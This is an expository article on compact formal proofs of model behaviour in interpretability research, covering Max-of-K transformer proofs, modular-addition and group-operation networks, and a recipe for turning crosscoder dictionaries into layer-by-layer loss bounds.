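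Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation like this by replacing the parts it leaves out with zeros or averages and measuring how well the altered model performs. This test provides evidence but not proof, because the true values could do more harm than zeros on some inputs. Gross and colleagues instead set every unexplained part to the most damaging value it could take, which they call pessimal ablation. Suppose the direct path can favour a wrong answer by at most 5, whatever the last number is, while attention and copying put the right answer ahead by 15. The right answer then wins by at least 10, and $C$ doesn't have to check each last number separately.

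### What a cheaper proof gives up

This table lists the costs and average bounds for six of the strategies. The last column and last two rows cover topics discussed later.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
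| Sub-cubic, QK table approximated | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, QK factors bounded separately | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

Brute force runs the model on every input, so its result is the exact accuracy.

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations, and the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on a theorem about attention. Suppose two positions before the last hold different numbers, $x$ and $y$, both smaller than the maximum. Gross and colleagues prove that attention's contribution to a wrong answer's lead lies between its value with $x$ in both positions and its value with $y$ in both. The worst inputs therefore repeat a single number, so $C$ only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other.

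For example, one group contains the inputs whose maximum is 50, whose last number is 30 and whose other two numbers are below 50. $C$ tries each number from 0 to 49 in both free positions, assuming the worst order. If 45 of the 50 candidates pass, the model is correct on every input whose two free numbers are among those 45, which covers $3 \times 45^2 = 6{,}075$ of the $7{,}500$ inputs in the group. $C$ counts the other 1,425 as wrong, though the model may get many of them right. This undercounting is one reason the cubic bound is below the true accuracy.

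A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of a maximum, a last number and a third number, so it relies more on the explanation of the model. Attention falls off so fast below the maximum that the exact value of a much smaller number hardly matters. For each maximum and last number, the proof fixes a gap and treats all numbers at least that far below the maximum as one group. It assumes that this group draws as much attention as the member that draws the most, and harms the answer as much as the most harmful member, even if these are different numbers. It counts inputs with a number inside the gap as wrong. The gaps are typically between 1 and 5, and in the model that the researchers examined most closely, the proof loses 6.9% of all inputs this way. A simple search for good gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only the time to check the gaps counts towards the proof's length.

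Choosing the worst value of each part independently can be very wasteful when the parts share a variable. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, and the functions take these values, depending on $x$ and $z$:

| | $y = 1$ | $y = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x,y)$ | 9 or 11 | −11 or −9 |
| $g(y,z)$ | −11 or −9 | 9 or 11 |

The true minimum is $-2$. Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately gives $-11 - 11 = -22$, because it uses $y = 2$ for $f$ and $y = 1$ for $g$. The mean+diff trick first averages $f$ over $x$, giving $\bar f(1) = 10$ and $\bar f(2) = -10$, and then uses

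$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)] \;+\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)]$$

Both terms on the right are $-1$, so the bound is $-2$, and no step considered $x$, $y$ and $z$ together. In the Max-of-K proofs, $f$ can be the direct path, which depends on the last number and the wrong answer under consideration. Then $g$ is the effect of copying, which depends on the maximum and the same wrong answer. The trick works because the direct path varies little with the last number. Without the trick, the average sub-cubic bound falls by half for about the same amount of computation.

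The proofs save more computation over brute force as the number of inputs grows. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. (Gross's comparison with GPT-4 in the interview with Filan was therefore much too low.) The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and gives an average accuracy bound of 88.4%.

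### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues propose that the length of a proof measures how well someone must understand the model to write it. To test this, they used a separate measure of understanding, which they call unexplained dimensionality. It is the count of numbers that a proof has to look up, given the structure it assumes. Brute force treats the model as an arbitrary function from $64^4$ inputs to 64 scores, which requires looking up $64^5 = 2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof requires only three 64-by-64 tables and two small tables for position, or 12,800 numbers. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to have lower unexplained dimensionality.

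Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proofs for the parts of the model they understood least. They found no way to bound the OV table without multiplying it out in full, which is why the sub-cubic proofs listed in the table of results all need about the same amount of computation. Proofs can also add to understanding of a model. Replacing the direct path with its average over last numbers barely changed the bounds, which shows that the direct path hardly depends on the last number. However, they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into these models.

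A short proof with a poor bound isn't a sign of understanding, so tightness matters as well. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of components, each the product of one column and one row, and gives the size of each. Some of the strategies replace the QK table with its largest component, which is on average about 620 times the size of the next. This component hardly varies with the last number and rises steadily with the number receiving attention, so it expresses the rule "attend to larger numbers" in matrix form. The ratio between the two sizes differs between models. The rule is a more faithful description of models with a higher ratio, and proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for them. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

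The pattern reverses across different strategies. Those that use more understanding have worse bounds because they also compress the model more, and compression loses detail. A fair comparison therefore has to consider both proof length and the tightness of the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs this way, as a test of the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers found by other methods.

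### Small errors with large bounds

A proof that replaces the QK table with its largest piece must bound the resulting error. The table is the product of four matrices: the embedding of the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix, and the embedding of the number receiving attention. A shorter proof is meant to avoid multiplying these in full. Gross and colleagues instead removed the largest one or two pieces from each matrix and computed the contribution of these pieces exactly. The remaining error is the product of the four leftover matrices, which look like random noise.

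The proof depends on how much this error can change the difference between the attention scores of two numbers. In conference slides, Gross and colleagues give the largest possible change as about 1.8 for the model they examined most closely. Multiplying some of the matrices and bounding the rest gives about 5.7. Bounding each multiplication in turn, which takes the least computation of these methods, gives about 97. A number's attention score rises by about 7 when the number increases by 1, so the real error is equivalent to changing a number by about a quarter. The bound of 97 allows for enough error to give a number 13 below the maximum a higher attention score than the maximum. Using this method for the QK circuit lowers the average accuracy bound from 67.5% to 31.6%. A standard alternative, which multiplies together one overall measure of size for each matrix, gives 2,732.

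The inflation comes from ignoring cancellation. The method uses the inequality

$$\max_{i,j}\big[(aB)_i - (aB)_j\big] \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k| \,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{k,i} - B_{k,j})$$

for a row vector $a$ and a matrix $B$. If $a = (1, 1)$ and $B$ has the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, then $aB = (1, 1)$, whose entries don't differ at all. But the entries of each row of $B$ differ by 1, so the bound is 2. With 32 terms of equal size and random signs, a sum is typically about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times the size of one term, whereas the worst case is 32 times. Each further multiplication can widen the gap.

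This is the problem of structureless noise. The leftovers are harmless in practice, but proving that they cancel, without multiplying out the matrices, requires a pattern that explains the cancellation, and the researchers didn't know of one. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for it. The noise in this model did have some structure, because the real error was larger than the error of about 1.3 they got by replacing the leftovers with random numbers from the same distribution. The real error is concentrated among large numbers, where the researchers guess that a little noise matters less because a large maximum usually has a bigger gap below it.

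The slides list three possible remedies: fine-tuning the model to remove the noise, bounding the noise by sampling, and replacing the proof with a heuristic argument that estimates the typical case. An SAE raises the same difficulty, since a proof also has to carry its reconstruction error through the rest of the model.

### A nonlinear layer that adds

The Max-of-K models have no MLP, so their proofs don't need to cover a layer of neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses MLPs, using transformers that add two numbers modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after division by 59). Attention in these models is fixed and equal for both numbers, so the only nonlinear step is an MLP with ReLU neurons (512 in the main model). Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had confirmed the link between the two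 only by running the model on all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ inputs.

The model represents a number $a$ as a point on a circle at angle $ka$, for a handful of frequencies $k$ that are multiples of $2\pi/59$. Averaging the points for $a$ and $b$ gives a point on the line at angle $k(a+b)/2$. To score the answers, the model needs the angle $k(a+b)$, so the MLP has to double it. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own phase $\phi_i$. Leaving out a factor that is the same for all neurons of that frequency, the neuron computes

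$$\text{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi_i\big)\big]$$

and adds this to the score of each answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. The phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\big)\big]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

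The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the approximation, as in estimating the area under a curve. The same explanation held for another 150 transformers.

This gives a short proof. If $h$ is the function under the integral, and the rectangle for neuron $i$ covers an interval $I_i$, the total error is at most

$$\sup_\phi |h'(\phi)| \;\sum_i \int_{I_i} |\phi - \phi_i|\, d\phi$$

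Yip and colleagues write $\text{ReLU}(x)$ as $x/2 + |x|/2$. The first term is linear and needs only a table. For the absolute value, the slope of $h$ is never more than 2, so $C$ only has to compute the widths of the rectangles from the weights. The time this takes grows with the number of neurons plus 59, and $C$ never runs the MLP on any input.

In the 2024 Topos Institute talk *Compact Proofs*, Gross gave the proved bound on the error as 0.6. The measured error was 0.04, and the baseline, which matches the average size of the integral itself, was 0.85. The bound is below the baseline, so it isn't vacuous, but it is 15 times the measured error. Gross took the gap as a sign that the researchers still didn't understand how the model aligns and scales the rectangles. The theorem is also narrower than those for Max-of-K, because it bounds the error of the MLP and not how often the model is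 right.

### Rival explanations of the same network

Proofs can also help decide between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that learn to combine two elements of a finite group. Its main example is the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects. Given two rearrangements $x$ and $y$, the network must output the rearrangement $x \star y$ that has the same effect as performing both. Two earlier teams had given conflicting accounts of how such networks do this.

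Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The weights contain small sets of vectors that the group's elements permute, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. As a result, the score of an answer $z$ depends, to a good approximation, only on $x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1}$, a rearrangement that leaves everything in place exactly when $z$ is correct. In an ideal network with this symmetry, the right answer's lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so it does not have to be computed for each pair.

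Their verifier takes the weights and an explanation, and builds an idealised network from the explanation. It then bounds the right answer's lead in the ideal network and the largest difference between the ideal scores and the real ones. A pair of inputs counts as correct if the difference is too small to erase the lead. As with any $C$, the bound is valid even when the explanation is false, so an "explanation" that just states a high accuracy can't produce a high bound.

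The resulting proof runs three times as fast as brute force and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, which favours their account for the networks with high bounds. A low bound is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the network works differently or that the proof overestimates the effect of small deviations. The speedup is also modest compared with the factor of four million for Max-of-K, partly because brute force has so few inputs to check.

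### What a language model lacks

A few lines of code can compute the correct answer to any input for each of these tasks, but no program can compute the correct next word of a text. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends from accuracy to prediction loss, so a theorem could instead bound a model's loss on a particular collection of documents. But such a proof would be useful only if it took less computation than running the model on every document.

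The input sets were also finite and small. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ combinations of three tokens to examine, or 16 billion pairs. Real texts contain thousands of tokens rather than four, and some texts are far more likely than others.

Each model also had just one nonlinear step, either a softmax or a layer of ReLUs. None had layer normalisation, which most language models use to rescale the vector between steps. The bound on an error of 1.8 can reach 97 within a single attention head, so tracking such errors through the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B is unlikely to work without a better way to handle noise. Gross and colleagues' slides list the exponential growth of computation with the number of layers as an open problem.

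People designed these proofs by hand, after months of studying one small architecture. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies this as the main bottleneck for larger models and proposes deriving the proof from a crosscoder instead. AI systems like the one that helped Nelson and colleagues check their theorem may already have made the mathematical argument easier to write than it was in 2024. But someone, or some automatic method, still has to work out what $C$ should compute, which requires understanding the network.

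In the Topos Institute talk, Gross suggested that an SAE's features could supply the cases for such a proof, though the SAE would need different training. If later layers are nonlinear, a proof has to cover combinations of active features, and the number of combinations grows multiplicatively. Gross therefore proposed replacing the usual penalty on total activity, $\sum_i |z_i|$, with $\prod_i (1 + |z_i|)$. One feature with strength 3 has the same total activity as three features with strength 1 each, but the product is 4 for the single feature and 8 for the three.

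## Turning a dictionary into a layer-by-layer proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a recipe that takes a model, a dataset and a crosscoder for that model, and specifies a computation $C$ that bounds the model's loss on the dataset, without requiring anyone to label features. The researchers tested parts of the recipe on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model of width 768 that writes simple English stories. Their main crosscoder has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on each token, and reconstructs the activations at 17 points in the model.

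### The loss that the dictionary predicts

The derivation starts with a simplified network that processes one vector at a time and ignores the other tokens in a text. Let $a^0 = x$ be the starting vector and $a^l$ the activation vector after layer $l$. Layer $l$ computes a function $f^l$, so $a^l = f^l(a^{l-1})$. The network has $N$ layers, and its loss is the distance $\lVert a^N - y \rVert$ between the final activation vector and the correct output $y$.

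The crosscoder has a single list of feature strengths $z$ for this input. It reconstructs the vector at each layer as $\hat a^l = \sum_v z_v w^l_v$, where $w^l_v$ is the direction of feature $v$ at layer $l$. (The researchers set the decoder's offsets to zero.) The direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through another point, so

$$\lVert a^N - y \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \hat a^N - y \rVert \;+\; \lVert a^N - \hat a^N \rVert$$

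Here $\lVert \hat a^N - y \rVert$ is the loss the dictionary predicts for the model, and $\lVert a^N - \hat a^N \rVert$ is the gap between the model and the dictionary.

The predicted loss takes little computation. As Gross told Filan, the proof includes the whole dataset, encoded as a list of the active features and their strengths on every token. $C$ multiplies these strengths by the features' directions at the last layer and compares the result with the correct output, without running any layers. Producing the list requires running the model and the crosscoder on the entire dataset, but that work counts as finding the proof, not checking it.

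Computing the gap directly would require running the full model to get $a^N$, which the proof is meant to avoid. The recipe therefore bounds the gap one layer at a time.

### How the error grows

At the start, $C$ can measure the distance between $x$ and $\hat a^0$, since $x$ requires only looking up the token's vector. Call this starting error $\varepsilon^0$. Now suppose that $C$ has already shown that the reconstruction before layer $l$ is within $\varepsilon^{l-1}$ of the true vector. Going through the point $f^l(\hat a^{l-1})$, which is what the layer would output if it received the reconstruction, gives

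$$\lVert a^l - \hat a^l \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f^l(a^{l-1}) - f^l(\hat a^{l-1}) \rVert + \lVert f^l(\hat a^{l-1}) - \hat a^l \rVert \;\le\; K^l \varepsilon^{l-1} + \tau^l$$

The layer's Lipschitz constant $K^l$ limits how much the layer can magnify the existing error. The feature transition error $\tau^l$ measures how far the layer's output, when given one reconstruction as input, lies from the dictionary's next reconstruction.

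For example, suppose every layer has a constant of 3 and a transition error of 0.1, and the starting error is also 0.1. After one layer the bound is $3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4$. After the next three layers it is 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1. The starting error accounts for 8.1 of the 12.1, and the transition error at the first layer accounts for 2.7. If the constant were 1, the errors would add up to 0.5 after four layers.

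A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of its final vector with an output vector for that token. Suppose that no two of these output vectors are more than 2 apart. A gap of $\varepsilon$ can then change the difference between two tokens' scores by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the loss by at most $2\varepsilon / \ln 2$ bits. With a predicted loss of 5.3 bits, a gap of 4.0 gives a bound of 16.8 bits per token, just below the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing over Llama-3-8B's vocabulary. A gap of 12.1 gives a bound of about 40 bits, so the bound goes from barely informative to vacuous in one layer.

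Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, use the same recursion to study the errors that compression introduces into a model's weights. They write it as a sum over layers, with each layer's own error multiplied by the growth factors of all later layers:

$$\varepsilon^N \;\le\; \sum_{i} \tau^i \prod_{j > i} K^j$$

(The starting error counts as $\tau^0$.) They checked the two-layer case in Lean, and the general case follows by induction. The recursion is therefore sound, but its usefulness depends on the sizes of $K$ and $\tau$.

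$K$ is large for real transformers. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an error can double even if the layer itself never magnifies it. For example, if the layer's output equals its input, the sum is twice the input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to control this growth by capping the size of the weight matrices throughout training. They also changed the architecture so that every operation had a bounded Lipschitz constant. Their 145-million-parameter model matched an ordinary baseline's next-token accuracy of 39.4%, but the proved upper bound on its Lipschitz constant was $10^{264}$. They think the bound may be very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no entry of the model's activation vectors exceeded 160, so the model was operating far from the worst case.

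Basu and colleagues measured how errors grow by slightly disturbing the activations of six language models with between 117 million and 8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, every layer shrank the error relative to the size of the activation vector. The largest growth at any one layer was a factor of 2.05 in GPT-2 Medium and between 1.11 and 1.33 in the other four models. They stress that these measurements don't guarantee how errors grow on other inputs. The contrast resembles the structureless noise in the Max-of-K models.

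### Treating the features separately

The recursion alone doesn't save any computation. To find $\tau^l$ for a token, $C$ would have to apply the layer to that token's reconstruction, and doing this at every layer takes as much computation as running the model. $C$ can save computation only by handling each feature once instead of handling each token. The crosscoder for TinyStories has 1,536 features, and its training data contains 2.1 million stories.

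For each feature $v$, the recipe therefore introduces a function $g^l_v(z_v)$, which represents the feature's typical contribution to layer $l$ when its strength is $z_v$. It depends on no other feature, and it is zero when the feature is inactive. Whatever these functions leave out goes into a remainder $h^l$:

$$f^l(\hat a^{l-1}) = \sum_v g^l_v(z_v) + h^l(z)$$

Applying the triangle inequality again gives

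$$\tau^l \;\le\; \lVert h^l(z) \rVert + \sum_v \big\lVert g^l_v(z_v) - z_v w^l_v \big\rVert$$

Each term in the sum compares what the layer does with one feature to where the dictionary puts that feature next. The term depends on only one number, $z_v$, so $C$ can tabulate it in advance for a range of strengths. A token with 20 active features then needs only 20 lookups per layer. The researchers acknowledge that this step assumes the functions are smooth enough for a table to cover them accurately.

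The remainder is small if the linear interaction assumption holds, meaning that a layer's response to several features together is close to the sum of its responses to each one alone. The response to a single feature can still be nonlinear, so "linear" refers to how the features combine.

A neuron that detects a combination violates the assumption. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$. It outputs 0 when only one feature is active with strength 1, and 1 when both are. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both 0 at strength 1, they fit the cases with one active feature exactly and miss the joint case by 1. If both are $1/3$ instead, each of the three cases is off by $1/3$. No other choice has a smaller worst error, because the three errors must add up to at least 1.

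Gross told Filan that treating a crosscoder as a complete explanation of a model implicitly makes this assumption. But a proof can't rely on it, so $C$ must compute an upper bound on the remainder. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives an explicit bound for MLP layers, based on the contributions of all but the strongest feature at each neuron. A large bound also shows where features alone fail to explain the computation.

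There is some evidence that the assumption is reasonable for MLPs. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, and found that the function from input features to output features was mostly linear in models with up to 410 million parameters. They measured this on sampled text, however, and a mostly linear function can still produce large errors for a few combinations of features. A worst-case bound has to cover those combinations if they occur in the dataset.

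The decomposition also lets us estimate the effect of removing one feature. Suppose $C$ has bounded the remainder by $\eta$ both for the original strengths and for the same strengths with feature $v$ set to zero. Then removing $v$ from the reconstruction changes the layer's output by $g^l_v(z_v)$, with an error of at most $2\eta$. This is an effect claim about a single layer, and extending it to the model's final output would again require the Lipschitz constants of the later layers.

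### Why an SAE on one layer falls short

*Interactions between crosscoder features* uses crosscoders because their features are shared across layers. An SAE trained on a single layer describes only one point in the computation, so $C$ would still have to run the rest of the model. For an SAE trained on layer 16 of a 32-layer model, a proof could list the strengths of the features on a text, but $C$ would have to run the first 16 layers to check them and the other 16 to find what output the reconstruction leads to.

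Training a separate SAE at every layer gives a reconstruction of each layer, but it doesn't match the features at one layer to those at the next. The crosscoder proof needs this match because $C$ compares the layer's response to feature $v$ with the direction of the same feature one layer later. With separate dictionaries, someone must first work out which features at the next layer each feature produces, and in what amounts. Interpretability researchers call this description a circuit.

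Ordinary SAE training does nothing to keep these circuits simple. Fillingham et al. (2025) start from the premise that SAEs trained in isolation can have features that needlessly affect many downstream features. Their benchmark, SCALAR, measures how sparse the connections are between the features of different SAEs. To reduce the unnecessary connections, they propose sharing weights between the SAEs of different layers.

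Farnik and colleagues address the same problem with a training penalty. They compute a slope for every pair of input and output features, which measures how much the output feature changes when the input feature changes slightly, and penalise the total size of these slopes. With about 32,000 features on each side, there are about a billion slopes per token, but if only 32 features are active on each side, all except 1,024 are zero. This makes the method practical, and training the two SAEs together takes about twice as long as training one standard SAE. The resulting connections were much sparser than those between ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction was only slightly worse.

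Farnik and colleagues also found that they could make the connections much sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that training creates some of this structure. A proof based on separate SAEs would need this kind of sparse account of the connections. But the method covers one MLP at a time, and a slope describes only small changes around an observed input.

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by giving each feature one strength for all layers, but this doesn't explain how a feature arises. Suppose that a model reads "The capital of France is" and attention brings information about France to the last token at layer 10. A crosscoder feature for that information has the same positive strength at the last token in every layer, but its direction vector is close to zero in the early layers and long from layer 10 onwards. The feature's earlier direction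 can't account for this change, so unless the proof tracks what attention brings from the other tokens, it must count almost the full length of the new direction as transition error. *fmxcoders* finds that only one or two layers effectively drive each crosscoder feature, which suggests that features may often appear this way.

### The strengths are taken as given

$C$ reads the strengths from the list instead of running the crosscoder's encoder. The encoder's input includes activations from every layer, so recomputing the strengths would mean running the whole model on every token. $C$ checks only that the listed strengths reconstruct the starting vector well enough and lead to small errors afterwards.

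This doesn't make the theorem less valid, since wrong strengths only weaken the bound. The crosscoder for TinyStories uses BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens. Like TopK, it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The proof also avoids this problem because it uses only the decoder, which just multiplies and adds.

The theorem shows that, for each text in the dataset, some combination of features stays within a certain distance of the model's activations, which is a kind of replacement claim. The theorem can't support an activation claim, such as that the feature labelled "French" is active on all French text, because that depends on the encoder, which isn't part of the theorem.

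In the TinyStories crosscoder, an automated method labelled one feature as the comma after "Once upon a time" and another as the comma after "One day". The two features have a cosine similarity of 0.999. If their directions are this close at every layer, crediting all of one feature's activity to the other in the list of strengths would leave the bound from $C$ almost unchanged. The dictionary would still track the model, but the list would contradict both labels.

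### Attention and layer normalisation

The explicit bound on the remainder covers only MLPs. Attention is harder to bound, partly because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves. For example, suppose a query $q$ attends to two other positions, which hold the numbers $r$ and $-r$ as both keys and values. The output is $r \tanh(qr)$. Near $q = 0$, a small change in $q$ changes the output by about $r^2$ times as much. This factor is 100 when $r = 10$, and it grows without limit as $r$ increases.

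Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds on this constant grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. The recursion can supply the bounded set, because the true vector lies within $\varepsilon^{l-1}$ of a known reconstruction. But a larger error bound makes this set larger, which can increase the constant.

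*Interactions between crosscoder features* begins by separating an attention head's default behavior from the behavior that particular features cause. The researchers compute the average activation at each position in a text and train the crosscoder on the deviations from it. Each query and key then has a mean part and a specific part, so the score, which is their product, splits exactly into four terms.

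This table shows the split for one-number vectors. The query is 3, with a mean part of 2 and a specific part of 1. One key is 3.5 and another is 3, and both have a mean part of 3.

| Term | What it captures | Key of 3.5 | Key of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean query × mean key | Whether the head looks at the whole text or only at recent tokens | 6 | 6 |
| Mean query × specific key | Tokens that attract attention whatever the query | 1 | 0 |
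| Specific query × mean key | Queries that raise scores in general | 3 | 3 |
| Specific query × specific key | Particular pairs of query and key | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total score | | 10.5 | 9 |

Adding the same number to all of a query's scores doesn't change the attention weights, so the term for a specific query and a mean key cancels in this example. The researchers report that it usually almost cancels in practice.

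The term for a specific query and a specific key splits further into pairs of features. If feature $k$ has strength $z_k$ at the query's position and feature $m$ has strength $z'_m$ at the key's position, the term is

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{m} z_k\, z'_m\, c_{km}, \qquad c_{km} = (W_Q w_k)^\top (W_K w_m)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The coefficients $c_{km}$ depend only on the weights and the dictionary, so $C$ can compute them once and reuse them for every text. In one example text, the coefficient for a single pair of features was far larger than all the others. If most heads behave like this, a proof could compute a few strong pairs exactly and bound the rest together.

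This covers only the scores. A proof must also account for how errors in the scores pass through the softmax and then the OV circuit, which does the copying. The researchers haven't worked out how to handle the OV circuit or turn the score decomposition into a formal bound.

They have not considered layer normalisation in detail. This operation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it greatly magnifies small differences when the entries are nearly equal. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.00001, differences can be magnified by a factor of up to about 316. One way around this is to use models without layer normalisation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* points to Stefan Heimersheim's 2024 result, which removed it from GPT-2 by fine-tuning. Newhouse and colleagues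 trained their models without it.

### No useful bound for a whole model yet

The recipe has not produced a non-vacuous bound for a whole language model. The steps for attention and layer normalisation are missing, and the researchers say that current crosscoders' errors are too large even if those steps are supplied. They describe the bounds within a single MLP layer as non-vacuous, based on measurements of how much of each neuron's input comes from its strongest feature. They could raise this share from 30% to 80% by changing the crosscoder's training. These bounds apply to the error that one layer adds, so they don't limit how badly the model predicts text.

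The crosscoder's reconstruction errors are a problem too, in addition to the loose worst-case reasoning. The researchers replaced the activity in one MLP at a time with the crosscoder's reconstruction and measured the loss. The results averaged above 90% in the first layer but only 13% in the last, on the same kind of score that was 98.2% for GPT-4's dictionary. No valid bound on the gap can be smaller than the gap itself, so a good proof would also need a better dictionary.

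Other dictionaries are also imperfect replacements for the model components they stand in for. In the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe replacing a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to several later ones. The altered model gave the same output as the original in about half of cases. The researchers made the direct interactions between features linear on any specific input, which makes individual outputs easier to trace. This would help little with a compact proof if the analysis had to be repeated for every input.

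Gross expected this outcome before the results were available. He told Filan that the bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous unless the dictionary had nearly as many features as the dataset has data points. A dictionary that large could give each data point its own feature, and checking the proof would take about as much compute as running the model on the whole dataset. He considered the way errors grow through the layers a less interesting problem, since it is common to all networks. He wanted to use the interaction remainder mainly to learn what a crosscoder fails to explain.

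*Interactions between crosscoder features* still expresses optimism that the bounds can improve. One could divide the transition error differently, for instance by treating several features at a neuron as important instead of one. $C$ could also group tokens that the model processes similarly and bound each group separately, as the Max-of-K proofs do with their inputs. The researchers expect that understanding the circuits connecting features would ultimately allow a non-vacuous proof. They expect most of these improvements to make the proofs longer.

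Even removing every transition error would lower the final bound only from 12.1 to 8.1 in the example with a Lipschitz constant of 3, because the starting error still triples at each layer. Grouping tokens could also slow this growth, since a layer may magnify errors less on a small set of similar inputs than on all inputs.

Another option is to train models that magnify errors less. Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on Shakespeare's text and kept the Lipschitz constant of the whole model below 2. It reached a lower loss than a larger baseline, though they note that the baseline may not have been well tuned. In such a model, the starting error of 0.1 could add at most 0.2 to the final gap. On web text, however, keeping the constant below 10 reduced next-token accuracy from 39.4% to 21.2%.

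## Several features acting on one neuron

The layer-by-layer proof needs an upper bound on the remainder, the part of a layer's output that the single-feature functions leave out. In an MLP, features combine nonlinearly only inside the neurons, so a proof can bound the remainder one neuron at a time.

### Keeping only the strongest feature

When an MLP receives a crosscoder's reconstruction, each active feature adds something to the input of each neuron. Feature $v$ contributes

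$$c_v = z_v\,(W_{\text{in}} w_v)_k$$

to neuron $k$, where $W_{\text{in}}$ is the MLP's first matrix, $w_v$ is the feature's direction just before the MLP, and the subscript picks out the $k$-th entry. The neuron adds a fixed number $b$, its bias, and outputs $\text{ReLU}(\sum_v c_v + b)$. *Interactions between crosscoder features* approximates this output by keeping only the dominant feature, the one whose contribution is largest in absolute value.

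ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so it never magnifies the difference between two inputs. If $c_{\max}$ is the dominant feature's contribution, then

$$\Big|\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v c_v + b\Big) - \text{ReLU}(c_{\max} + b)\Big| \;\le\; \Big|\sum_{v \ne \max} c_v\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{v \ne \max} |c_v|$$

Suppose three features contribute 3, 1 and $-0.5$ to a neuron with no bias. The true output is 3.5. Using only the dominant feature gives 3, an error of 0.5. The middle expression is also 0.5, because the two smaller contributions partly cancel. The expression on the right adds their absolute values, giving 1.5. It is cruder, but it splits into a separate amount for each feature, so we can tell which features cause the error.

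The paper derives its bound more roughly, from $\text{ReLU}(x) \le |x|$. This leaves bias terms in the bound, which the researchers drop from their measure of interaction because no feature causes them. In the inequality above, the bias is the same in both inputs and cancels.

The bound can be positive even when there is no error. With a bias of $-5$, the neuron in the example outputs 0 whether it receives all three features or only the strongest, yet the crude bound is still 1.5. A more careful proof could first check whether the neuron can be active. Here the neuron's input is at most $3 + 1.5 - 5 = -0.5$, so it is never active and the proof can ignore it.

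### The interaction metric

An error inside a neuron matters only through what the neuron writes to the residual stream. The researchers therefore measure the interaction between the dominant feature $i$ and another feature $j$ at neuron $k$ as

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert (W_{\text{out}})_k \rVert}{N}\;\big|\, z_j\,(W_{\text{in}} w_j)_k \,\big|$$

The strength $z_j$ is how active the other feature is on this token, and $(W_{\text{in}} w_j)_k$ is how sensitive the neuron is to that feature's direction. The length of the neuron's output vector, $\lVert (W_{\text{out}})_k \rVert$, converts an error in the neuron into an error in the residual stream. Dividing by $N$, which is proportional to the average length of the residual stream after the MLP, makes layers comparable.

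The formula does not include the dominant feature's strength. Feature $i$ matters only because it is the one the approximation keeps, and $I_k(i,j)$ is the amount a proof must allow for leaving out $j$.

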